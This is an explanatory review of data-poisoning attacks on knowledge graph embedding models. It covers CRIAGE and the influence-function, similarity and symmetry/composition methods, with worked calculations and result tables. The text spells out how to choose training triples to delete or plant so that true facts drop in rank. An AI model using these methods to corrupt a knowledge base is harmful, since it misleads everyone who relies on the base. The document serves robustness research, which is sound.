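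These correlations are very good, but the test conditions favoured the estimate. The embeddings had only ten dimensions, and the graphs are dense. The average entity is the tail of about 114 training triples in Nations and 39 in Kinship, so a single edit is a small change, as the Taylor approximation requires. The result may not carry over to WN18, which averages only 3.5 triples per tail.

### Attacks on all test facts and on the least certain ones

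The attack experiments, on WN18 and YAGO3-10, only add triples, one per target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compare three versions of CRIAGE. The basic version lowers the target's score. The second raises the score of a decoy, the false triple that the model ranks just behind the target. The third uses whichever of the two has the larger estimated effect. One baseline adds a random triple with the target's tail. The other, the "opposite" attack, skips the estimate and feeds −z to the decoder.

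Every attack targeted two sets of facts, the full test set of 5,000 and a subset of 100 that the model answered correctly but by the smallest margins over the best wrong answer. The table gives Hits@1 in percent after retraining.

| Targets | Model | No edits | Random | Opposite | Lower target | Raise decoy | Larger estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YAGO3-10, all | DistMult | 37.0 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
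| YAGO3-10, all | ConvE | 41.2 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| WN18, all | DistMult | 93.1 | 91.1 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| WN18, all | ConvE | 93.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| YAGO3-10, least certain | DistMult | 100 | 87.6 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| YAGO3-10, least certain | ConvE | 100 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 54.8 |
| WN18, least certain | DistMult | 100 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
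| WN18, least certain | ConvE | 100 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 79.5 | 78.4 |

According to the paper's introduction, the attack lowered Hits@1 by up to 50.7% on YAGO3-10 and 27.3% on WN18. Both figures are for DistMult on the 100 least certain facts. On all test facts, the same attack lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 10.1 and 15.2 percentage points, respectively.

The small subset exaggerates vulnerability in two ways. Its Hits@1 starts at 100 by construction, so it can only fall, and its facts have such narrow margins that a slight disturbance can reverse them. On YAGO3-10, random additions lowered Hits@1 by 12.4 points for DistMult and 17 for ConvE. The additions CRIAGE chose lowered it by 38 and 28 points more than the random ones did, so CRIAGE did find unusually damaging triples for these targets.

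For the larger set, Pezeshkpour and colleagues presumably pooled the additions for all 5,000 targets, as later studies did. In that case, the attack added up to 5,000 false triples, or about 3.5% of WN18's training set and 0.5% of YAGO3-10's.

Raising the decoy worked better than lowering the target in all eight rows. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that a false triple's score is easier to change because the graph contains no evidence for it. They also conclude that models trained on YAGO3-10 are more robust than those trained on WN18. This is true on the full test sets when the drop is measured in percentage points, but the order reverses when it is measured relative to the starting value. DistMult lost 27% of its Hits@1 on YAGO3-10 and 16% on WN18. Performance on the least certain facts also fell further on YAGO3-10.

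Many of the planted triples make no sense. For DistMult, CRIAGE chose (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria) to attack (Princess Henriette, hasChild, Violante Bavaria), although Al Jazira is a football club and Violante Bavaria is a person. It chose (Gmina Krzeszyce, hasGender, Amsterdam), whose head is a Polish municipality, to attack a triple giving Amsterdam as a footballer's birthplace. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that most such edits are aimed at changing the tail's apparent type, from a person to a club or from a city to a gender. An attacker who needs to avoid notice would have trouble using these edits, because a simple check on which entity types a relation allows would reject them.

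### Explaining predictions and finding planted errors

The triple whose removal would most damage a prediction is useful both to an attacker and to someone trying to understand the prediction, because it is the evidence the model relies on most. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected the triples that CRIAGE would remove for predictions on YAGO3-10 and looked for patterns that recurred in more than 90% of cases. Both models, for instance, inferred that someone has a child from the fact that their spouse does. DistMult often inferred a location through a capital city, while ConvE used neighbouring places, which is a mistake because a neighbour can be in another country. The patterns for DistMult include all four that Yang and colleagues' earlier method extracted from the same graph.

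The estimate can also help to find false triples. A random error should fit badly with the facts around it and contribute little to predicting them. To test this, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 true training triples and, for each, added one false triple with the same tail. After retraining DistMult, they picked the neighbour whose removal would lower the true triple's score least.

CRIAGE found the error in 42% of cases when its head and relation were both random, and in 55% when only the head was random and the relation matched the true triple's. Choosing the neighbour with the lowest score found it in 16% and 26% of cases respectively, and guessing found it in 19.7%. With two guesses allowed, CRIAGE found the error in 62% and 76% of cases.

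Finding errors in a real graph would be harder. The method relied on each neighbourhood holding exactly one error, and the 19.7% for guessing implies that a typical neighbourhood had only about five candidates. Someone checking a real graph wouldn't know which neighbourhoods contain errors, and would wrongly flag a true triple in every clean one. The planted errors were also random, so the experiment does not test whether the method would find triples chosen by an attacker. A filtering defence would have to find such triples without knowing which neighbourhoods contain them.

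### Later re-tests

Pezeshkpour and colleagues released the code for CRIAGE, so later studies could run it unchanged, but most adapted it. Both 2021 papers by Bhardwaj and colleagues extended it to edits around either of the target's entities. The table compares the targets' MRR after CRIAGE's edits with the MRR after random edits in the same neighbourhood.

| 2021 paper | Edit | Model | Benchmark | No edits | CRIAGE | Random |
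| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance attribution | deletion | DistMult | WN18RR | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Instance attribution | deletion | DistMult | FB15k-237 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Instance attribution | addition | DistMult | WN18RR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Instance attribution | addition | DistMult | FB15k-237 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Inference patterns | addition | DistMult | WN18RR | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
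| Inference patterns | addition | ConvE | WN18RR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Inference patterns | addition | ConvE | FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Inference patterns | addition | DistMult | WN18 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Inference patterns | addition | ConvE | WN18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The instance-attribution paper has no results for ConvE because the code stopped with a "singular matrix" error. The estimate requires inverting a matrix built from the Hessian, and a singular matrix has no inverse. This happens when the loss is flat in some direction, so it doesn't determine how far the tail should move in that direction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had written that the Hessian is invertible in practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that other training settings might avoid the error, but they know of no systematic way to find them. The code did run on ConvE in the inference-pattern paper,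 where Bhardwaj and colleagues trained with the binary loss that CRIAGE assumes. The instance-attribution paper used the softmax loss, which may be why the code failed there.

CRIAGE's deletions hurt DistMult clearly more than random ones on WN18RR and slightly more on FB15k-237. The softmax loss doesn't explain the modest effect, because Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the deletions on a DistMult trained with the binary loss and got similar results, 0.67 and 0.63. A likelier cause is CRIAGE's assumption that only the tail's embedding changes. On WN18RR, an influence function without this restriction chose deletions from the same neighbourhoods that lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.28. The influence function is also a first-order estimate, so the Taylor approximation alone can't explain the gap.

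The additions were little better than random ones anywhere, even on WN18, one of the original benchmarks. The contrast with the 2019 results is smaller than it looks. In the original experiments, the basic version lowered DistMult's MRR on all of WN18's test facts from 0.938 to 0.890, while random additions lowered it to 0.926. The difference was 0.036, compared with 0.02 in the re-test. Neither 2021 paper mentions the version that raises a decoy, which did more damage in the original experiments, and neither tried the least certain facts, where the largest original effects appeared.

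Rossi and colleagues tested deletions with an adapted version of CRIAGE's code, on 100 correct tail predictions per model and benchmark. CRIAGE ran on ConvE without trouble but had little effect. It lowered Hits@1 by 0.07 on YAGO3-10 and 0.17 on WN18RR, while Zhang and colleagues' method lowered it by 0.88 and 0.85. The two methods tied only on FB15k-237, at 0.29. On ComplEx, which the original study had not tested, CRIAGE lowered Hits@1 by at most 0.18 across the five benchmarks.

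Rossi and colleagues point out that CRIAGE can choose only triples whose tail is one of the target's two entities. This restriction probably explains much of the gap on YAGO3-10. The club a footballer plays for is good evidence of where he was born, but he is the head of that triple, so CRIAGE can't delete it. The restriction explains less of the gap on WN18RR, where the most useful evidence is often the target's mirrored triple. That triple's tail is the target's head, so CRIAGE could have chosen it.

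CRIAGE had its weakest result in the most recent test. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 and deleted one triple for each of 50 top-ranked test facts. CRIAGE's deletions lowered MRR only to 0.973, the smallest drop among the five methods they compared, while Zhang and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.89. The reported averages imply that CRIAGE's deletions moved only two of the 50 facts out of first place, one to second and the other to seventh.

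## Deleting the most influential training triple

Zhang and colleagues' attack and CRIAGE both estimate an edit's effect through the embedding of a single entity. In their 2021 instance-attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared whole triples instead. They borrowed existing methods that explain an image or text classifier's prediction by finding the training examples that influenced it. Each method scores the influence φ(z, x) of every training triple x in the neighbourhood of the target triple z, and the attacker deletes the triple with the highest score.

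### Instance similarity

The cheapest methods assume that a prediction depends most on the training triples that the model represents as most similar to it. A scoring function returns only a single number per triple, so Bhardwaj and colleagues stop the calculation one step early, before the final sum. For DistMult, this leaves the vector

v(h, r, t) = (h₁r₁t₁, h₂r₂t₂, …, h_k r_k t_k),

whose entries add up to the score. ComplEx gives the real part of each product hᵢrᵢconj(tᵢ). ConvE gives the output of its network multiplied position by position with the tail, and TransE gives −(h + r − t). There are three ways to compare the vectors of the target and a training triple:

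- dot product: φ(z, x) = v(z) · v(x)
- Euclidean: φ(z, x) = −‖v(z) − v(x)‖
- cosine: φ(z, x) = v(z) · v(x) / (‖v(z)‖ ‖v(x)‖)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the earlier DistMult example, Karl = (1, 2), affiliated with = (3, 1) and Joe = (2, 1), so the target's vector is (1·3·2, 2·1·1) = (6, 2). Suppose the graph also contains (Karl, owns, Account42), with owns = (1, 2) and Account42 = (3, 1). Its vector is (1·1·3, 2·2·1) = (3, 4), and the cosine similarity is

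(6·3 + 2·4) / (√(6² + 2²) · √(3² + 4²)) = 26 / (6.32 · 5) = 0.82.

A second training triple, (Karl, works for, Acme), has the vector (5, 12) if works for = (5, 2) and Acme = (1, 3). Its cosine similarity to the target is only 0.66, and its Euclidean distance from the target is 10.05, compared with 3.61 for the account triple. But its dot product with the target is 54, compared with 26 for the account triple, because its vector is longer. An attacker using cosine similarity or Euclidean distance would delete the account triple, while one using the dot product would delete the job triple.

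If the graph contained the target's mirrored triple, (Joe, affiliated with, Karl), the cosine and Euclidean measures would rank that triple highest instead. DistMult multiplies the same three embeddings for both triples, so the mirrored triple has the same vector as the target, (6, 2). The dot product would still be higher for the job triple, at 54 compared with 40.

Choosing deletions for 100 DistMult targets with the cosine measure took 0.07 seconds on WN18RR and 0.15 seconds on FB15k-237, given a list of each target's neighbours.

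### Gradient similarity and influence functions

Gradient similarity compares the effects that two triples have on training. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on triple x with respect to all the model's parameters θ. A small training step on x changes the parameters by −s·g(x), where s is the step size, and this changes the loss on the target by approximately

−s · g(z) · g(x).

If the dot product g(z) · g(x) is large and positive, training on x also makes the target more plausible, so deleting x should make it less plausible. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this dot product, as well as the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between the same two gradients. Their code computes a separate gradient for each neighbour, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the neighbourhood. For 100 DistMult targets, the three versions took 7 to 9 seconds on WN18RR and 109 to 141 seconds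 on FB15k-237.

Influence functions, the general technique that Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared with CRIAGE, also account for how firmly the rest of the training data holds each parameter in place. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The score is

φ(z, x) = g(z) · H⁻¹ g(x),

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss, now taken over all the parameters. Up to a constant, H⁻¹g(x) is the estimated shift in the parameters after retraining without x. Multiplying it by g(z) gives the resulting increase in the target's loss.

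Including the Hessian can change which candidate for deletion ranks first. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (1, 1), and two candidates have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). Their dot products with the target's gradient are 2 and 1.5, so the first candidate ranks higher. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter, so that the Hessian H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the influence scores are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1.5/1 = 1.5, and the second candidate ranks higher. Deleting the first candidate has less effect because the other training data would keep the first parameter almost where it was.

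The full Hessian of a real model is far too large to store. DistMult on WN18RR has about 8.1 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 66 trillion entries. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore estimate only the vector H⁻¹g(z), once per target, using LiSSA, an algorithm that works from samples of the training data. They then take the dot product of this vector with each neighbour's gradient. They also add a damping term to the Hessian to ensure that it has an inverse; CRIAGE's code stopped on ConvE because the Hessian had no inverse.

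Even with this shortcut, each target takes about as much computation as one full pass through the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, Bhardwaj (2022) reports that processing 100 targets took 79 minutes for DistMult on either graph. For ConvE, it took 3.5 hours on WN18RR and 4.8 hours on FB15k-237.

### Turning an influential triple into an addition

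All these methods score triples already in the graph, so they can't directly rank the millions of possible additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead find the most influential training triple, keep the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other entity with the one whose embedding is most dissimilar. They measure dissimilarity by cosine distance for the multiplicative models and by Euclidean distance for TransE. This requires comparing one entity with at most about 40,000 others.

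Suppose (Karl, owns, Account42) is the most influential triple in the DistMult example, and the entity least similar to Account42 = (3, 1) is Account9 = (−3, −1). The attacker adds the false triple (Karl, owns, Account9). The true triple scores 3 + 4 = 7 and the false one −7, so training on the false triple pulls the embeddings of Karl and "owns" in the opposite direction from training on the true one. The attacker hopes this cancels some of the true triple's influence on the target.

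The method is a heuristic and doesn't estimate the effect of the new triple. The influential triple also remains in the graph. Training can fit the false triple by moving Account9's embedding instead of Karl's, which would do little damage to the target.

### Deletions on WN18RR

The targets are the top-ranked test triples described earlier, up to 100 per model and graph, with one deletion for each. The limit of 100 keeps the computation of influence functions manageable. On WN18RR, the three multiplicative models ranked 38% to 41% of the test triples first in both directions, but TransE did so for only 15 triples (0.5%). On FB15k-237, the share was 4% to 6% for all four models, so the targets there are an unusually easy sample of the test set.

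The table gives the targets' MRR on WN18RR after one deletion per target and retraining. Every value was 1.00 before the attack.

| Deletion chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, anywhere in the graph | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Random, in the neighbourhood | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
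| Instance similarity, dot product | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Instance similarity, Euclidean | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Instance similarity, cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Gradient similarity, dot product | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Gradient similarity, Euclidean | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

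Deleting one well-chosen triple per target was enough to ruin most of the multiplicative models' best predictions. After deletions chosen with the cosine measure, DistMult ranked the correct answer first in only 16% of queries. These queries contribute 0.16 of the remaining MRR of 0.25, so the average reciprocal rank in the other queries was about 0.11. The effect was even larger for a DistMult model trained with the binary loss, whose MRR fell to 0.12.

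For TransE, Zhang and colleagues' older attack gave the lowest MRR, but the MRR for the cosine measure was only 0.02 higher. With 15 targets, such a small gap is not evidence that either attack is better.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested Gradient Rollback, a method by Lawrence and colleagues that tracks how each triple changes the embeddings during training. It did no better than random deletion in the neighbourhood. A software error affected the published results, but the corrected ones in Bhardwaj's thesis are much the same, at 0.92 for DistMult and 0.94 for ConvE.

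### Why the cheap measures worked on DistMult and ComplEx

The cosine measure did as much damage as the influence function on DistMult and ComplEx, and it ran about 70,000 times faster on DistMult. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the slow Hessian calculation may be unnecessary and that shallow models are highly vulnerable to naive attacks.

WN18RR may also have been an easy test, because the decisive triple is often the target's mirror image, with subject and object swapped. For each of the seven methods, Bhardwaj gives the ComplEx target whose rank changed most, and in all seven cases the deleted triple was the target's mirror image. For example, three methods attacked (departed, derivationally related form, snuff it) by deleting (snuff it, derivationally related form, departed). As the hand calculation showed, DistMult gives a triple and its mirror image the same vector. ComplEx does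 too if the relation's embedding is purely real, as it should be for a symmetric relation. The cosine and Euclidean measures therefore find the mirror image. The dot product can miss it in favour of a triple with a longer vector, which fits its failure on both models.

The same example also shows how unstable a target's rank is once its supporting triple is deleted. All three methods deleted the same triple for this target, but its rank changed by about 6,700 places with the Euclidean measure, 36,700 with gradient cosine and 40,000 with the influence function. The difference must come from the deletions made for other targets or from variation in retraining. It has almost no effect on MRR, because the reciprocal of a rank that large is practically zero.

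Deleting the reverse of the target triple does not always work. The gradient cosine attack deleted (passion, derivationally related form, love) to target (love, derivationally related form, passion), but the target's rank didn't change. WordNet has separate entities for several senses of "love" and "passion", and the links among them still supported the prediction.

### ConvE looked robust to weak attacks

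Low damage from one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. The most damaging instance similarity attack left ConvE with an MRR of 0.84, compared with 0.82 after random deletion in the neighbourhood. Deletions chosen by Euclidean comparison of gradients lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.17, the lowest value for any of the four models. If the study had included only instance similarity and the older attacks, ConvE would have appeared to be the most robust model on WN18RR, with an MRR no lower than 0.71.

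*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast. It averaged five runs and corrected how the original study computed ranks after an attack. ConvE's MRR was 0.98 after deletions chosen by the cosine similarity of triple vectors and 0.17 after deletions chosen by the cosine similarity of gradients.

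Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that instance similarity fails because ConvE's triple vectors come from a deeper network and not directly from the embeddings. A more specific explanation is that ConvE puts the head and the relation through its network but not the tail. Reversing a triple therefore generally gives a very different vector, so instance similarity misses the mirrored triple.

Comparing gradients should still make it possible to match a triple with its mirror image, in which the head and tail are swapped. In this study, the model trains on each triple in both directions, predicting the tail from the head and the head from the tail, with the same relation embedding for both. For ConvE, a triple and its mirror image therefore produce the same two queries with the same answers, so their gradients should be almost identical.

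### Additions on WN18RR

Additions did far less damage than deletions. The next table gives the best result from each family of methods. The starting MRR was again 1.00.

| Model | Random, anywhere | Random, in the neighbourhood | Zhang and colleagues | Best instance similarity | Best gradient similarity | Influence function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistMult | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
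| ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ConvE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TransE | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Random additions barely affected the multiplicative models, so the drops of 0.11 to 0.14 from the best chosen additions are probably real effects. They are much smaller than the drops of 0.72 to 0.83 from the best deletions, as expected if the decisive triple remains in the graph.

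No chosen addition damaged TransE more than a random one in the same neighbourhood. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the kind of fact that TransE ranked first. Most of its 15 targets use hierarchical relations, such as "has part", and for 13 of them the triple that the cosine measure found most influential has the same relation as the target. If the target is (B, has part, C), the influential triple might be (A, has part, B). Deleting it cuts B off from the level above. The corresponding addition, (D, has part, B), gives B another parent but leaves the hierarchy intact, so TransE can still use the hierarchy to predict the target.

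This explains why the chosen additions were weak but not why random ones were so harmful. The small number of targets may partly explain the harm, since one target falling from first place to near the bottom lowers the MRR by 0.07.

### Results on FB15k-237

On FB15k-237, random edits did much more damage and the chosen edits were only slightly worse for the model.

| Edit | Model | Random, anywhere | Random, in the neighbourhood | Zhang and colleagues | Best instance similarity | Best gradient similarity | Influence function |
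| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | DistMult | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Deletion | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Deletion | ConvE | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Deletion | TransE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Addition | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Addition | ComplEx | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
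| Addition | ConvE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Addition | TransE | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Deleting 100 random triples from a training set of 272,115 lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68, far more than so small a change should. Most of the measured drop on this graph therefore has little to do with which triples are deleted, and Betz and colleagues attribute much of it to the way the study computed ranks. The study's headline figure for DistMult, a 44% fall in MRR from the best deletions, includes this effect.

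The gap between chosen and random deletions in the same neighbourhood is a fairer measure of the attack. For the best new method, that gap was between 0.08 and 0.10 on all four models, compared with as much as 0.65 on WN18RR. For additions, it was between 0.03 and 0.06. Even these small gaps may overstate the effect of chosen additions, because they use the best of seven methods, and the two kinds of random addition to ComplEx differ from each other by 0.03.

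The attacks are weaker on FB15k-237 partly because it is much denser than WN18RR and so usually contains more evidence for each fact. Bhardwaj gives the example of the target (*Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, story by, J. K. Rowling) on ComplEx. The cosine measure selected a relevant triple, which names Rowling as the author of another film in the series, *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, but deleting it did not change the target's rank. The two films share a cast, genres and award nominations, so the model still had plenty of evidence that they belong together. An attacker would have to delete several of these triples together, but all the methods here score triples one at a time.

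## Raising false answers through symmetry, inversion and composition

The additions in the instance-attribution paper did little damage, probably because the evidence for the target stayed in the graph. In their inference-pattern paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues leave that evidence in place and add evidence for a decoy.

Since the filtered setting rules out adding the decoy itself, the attacker adds triples from which the model is likely to infer it. The paper uses three patterns, written here as rules:

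- symmetry: (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x)
- inversion: (x, rᵢ, y) ⇒ (y, r, x)
- composition: (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y)

In each rule, the decoy is the conclusion on the right, and the attacker adds the triples on the left. Suppose the target is (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) and the decoy is (Karl, affiliated with, Bob). A symmetry attack adds (Bob, affiliated with, Karl), an inversion attack adds (Bob, has affiliate, Karl), and a composition attack adds both (Karl, deposits into, Account9) and (Account9, is owned by, Bob).

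With one decoy for each of its two entities, a target costs two additions under symmetry or inversion and four under composition.

### Choosing relations, decoys and middle entities

Bhardwaj and colleagues split the search into three smaller steps to avoid scoring millions of possible additions. The composition attack requires all three steps, the inversion attack requires the first two, and the symmetry attack requires only the choice of decoy.

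The first step finds the relations by doing algebra on their embeddings. In TransE, a relation and its inverse should add up to zero, so if affiliated with is (2, −1), its inverse should lie near (−2, 1). Two relations compose into a third if their vectors add up to it, as (1, 1) and (1, −2) add up to (2, −1). For the multiplicative models, the paper assumes that multiplying the head by the relation, position by position, roughly gives the tail. A relation and its inverse should then multiply to 1 at every position, and two relations compose into a third if their product is close to it. If affiliated with is (3, 1), the relations (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2) match it exactly.

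This assumption is loose, because DistMult gives a triple a high score whenever the sum of products is large. In the earlier example, Karl times "affiliated with" is (3, 2), while Joe is at (2, 1). The search also returns the closest relation even when the graph contains no real inverse. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, it paired the relation from an ethnicity to its people with a relation between places. Bhardwaj calls the entity types of these two relations "loosely" inverse, which seems to overstate the match.

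For the second step, choosing the decoy, the paper tries three methods. The first is a soft truth score, which measures how well the model's own scores obey a rule. It turns the score of each triple into a probability p, as in the binary loss, and rates the rule "A implies B" at

1 − p(A) · (1 − p(B)).

If the model gives the addition A a probability of 0.9 and the decoy B only 0.1, the rule's value is 1 − 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.19. If both have 0.9, it is 0.91. The attacker picks the decoy with the lowest value, where the model's predictions break the pattern most clearly, hoping that adding A will make them follow it. This reasoning fails for a symmetry attack on DistMult, which gives A and B the same probability p. The value is then 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the method picks the decoy whose probability is closest to 0.5.

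The second method picks the false triple ranked directly below the target, as CRIAGE does. The third picks the entity whose embedding has the greatest cosine distance from that of the entity it replaces. In DistMult, such a decoy can also lower the target's score directly. If Bob's vector points away from Joe's, changing Karl's vector to fit Bob better makes it fit Joe less well.

In the third step, a composition attack needs a middle entity, such as Account9. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the one that gives the rule its highest soft truth. But a rule with a false premise counts as true, so once the decoy is fixed, the soft truth is highest when the two added triples are least plausible. The chosen triples are often absurd. To attack (Mila Kunis, gender, Female), one version of the attack added two triples, one in which Kunis acts in a film called Autism and one that puts Autism's headquarters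 in a city called Male. Bhardwaj and colleagues concede that this step could be improved.

Choosing all the additions for a symmetry attack on WN18 took 20 to 35 seconds, depending on the model and method. Choosing additions for a composition attack with soft truth took 8 to 101 minutes, because this method compares many clusters of possible middle entities.

### Why a reversed triple supports the decoy

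In DistMult, the order of head and tail makes no difference to the score. With Karl = (1, 2), affiliated with = (3, 1) and Bob = (−1, 2),

f(Karl, affiliated with, Bob) = 1·3·(−1) + 2·1·2 = 1

f(Bob, affiliated with, Karl) = (−1)·3·1 + 2·1·2 = 1.

Training on the reversed triple therefore has the same effect on the embeddings as training on the decoy. The gradient of this score with respect to Karl's embedding is (3·(−1), 1·2) = (−3, 2). Adding 0.3 times this gradient moves the embedding to (0.1, 2.6). Bob's score rises from 1 to 4.9 and Joe's falls from 8 to 3.2, so Bob now outranks Joe. The filtered setting doesn't remove Bob from the ranking, because the graph contains only the reversed triple.

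In ComplEx, the imaginary part of the relation vector breaks the symmetry. Write one entry of the relation as a + bi, and the matching entry of h · conj(t) as u + vi. That position contributes

au − bv

to the score. Swapping head and tail flips the sign of v and leaves u alone, so the contribution of the reversed triple is au + bv. The real part a therefore supports both directions equally, and the imaginary part b favours one at the expense of the other.

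For example, let h = 2 + i and t = 1 + 3i, so that h · conj(t) = 5 − 5i. With r = 3, the decoy and its reverse both score 15. With r = 3 + i, the decoy scores 20 and its reverse scores 10. With r = i, the decoy scores 5 and its reverse scores −5.

How much the reversed triple raises the decoy's score also depends on a and b. If training moves only the head to fit the reversed triple, the decoy's score rises in proportion to a² − b², compared with a² + b² if training used the decoy itself. For r = 3 + i, that is 8 against 10, so the reversed triple is 80% as effective. If b is larger than a, adding the reversed triple lowers the decoy's score.

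Bhardwaj and colleagues also class ConvE as a model that gives a triple and its mirror image equal or similar scores. ConvE's formula gives little reason to expect this. A more likely cause is that the model trains in both directions with a single relation embedding, so training on (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) includes predicting Bob from Karl and "affiliated with". Answering the decoy's query requires the same prediction. Some implementations use a separate relation embedding for each direction and might be less vulnerable, but the study did not include one.

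For TransE, the paper gives a different account. Training on (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) pulls Karl towards Bob plus the relation vector, and this displacement changes the target's score. It doesn't support the decoy. If the added triple fits perfectly, then h = t′ + r, where t′ is Bob, and the decoy misses by

h + r − t′ = 2r.

If affiliated with is (2, −1) and Bob is at (0, 4), a perfect fit moves Karl from (1, 2) to (2, 3). Bob's score as an answer gets slightly worse, falling from −4.24 to −4.47. Joe is at (3, 2) and his score stays at −1, so the attack achieves nothing in this case. Whether the displacement hurts the target depends on where the decoy entity lies.

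### Results

The attacks target test triples that the clean model ranked in the top ten. For DistMult on WN18RR, a symmetry attack on all 1,315 targets adds at most 2,630 triples, equal to 3% of the training graph, and a composition attack adds at most twice as many.

The table gives the targets' MRR after retraining, with each pattern represented by its lowest value among the three ways of choosing decoys. The random additions come from the target's neighbourhood.

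| Benchmark | Model | No edits | Random | Zhang and colleagues | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
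| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| WN18 | DistMult | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| WN18 | ComplEx | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
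| WN18 | TransE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

On WN18RR, symmetry attacks lowered the MRR of the three multiplicative models by about a third, far more than any earlier addition attack. Against TransE, they only matched Zhang and colleagues' attack, and random additions were nearly as effective. The best method of choosing decoys varied by model. It was cosine distance on DistMult and soft truth on ConvE, while soft truth and rank tied on ComplEx.

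Many of the damaged predictions probably dropped only from first place to second. After the best attack on ConvE, 28% of the correct answers still ranked first, and the other 72% had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.46, close to the 0.5 of second place. One successful decoy per query should produce this result. The best deletions did much more damage, leaving an average reciprocal rank of about 0.11 among DistMult's failed queries. The two outcomes are equally bad for someone who reads only the top answer, but the decoy attack may change little for someone who checks the top ten.

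Some targets fell much further. One version of the symmetry attack lowered (date, hypernym, month) by about 13,400 places on ComplEx. A single decoy can't cause a drop that large, so the additions for this target, or those for other targets, must also have changed the target's own score. This target had 11 neighbouring triples, while the target whose rank changed least under the same attack had 146.

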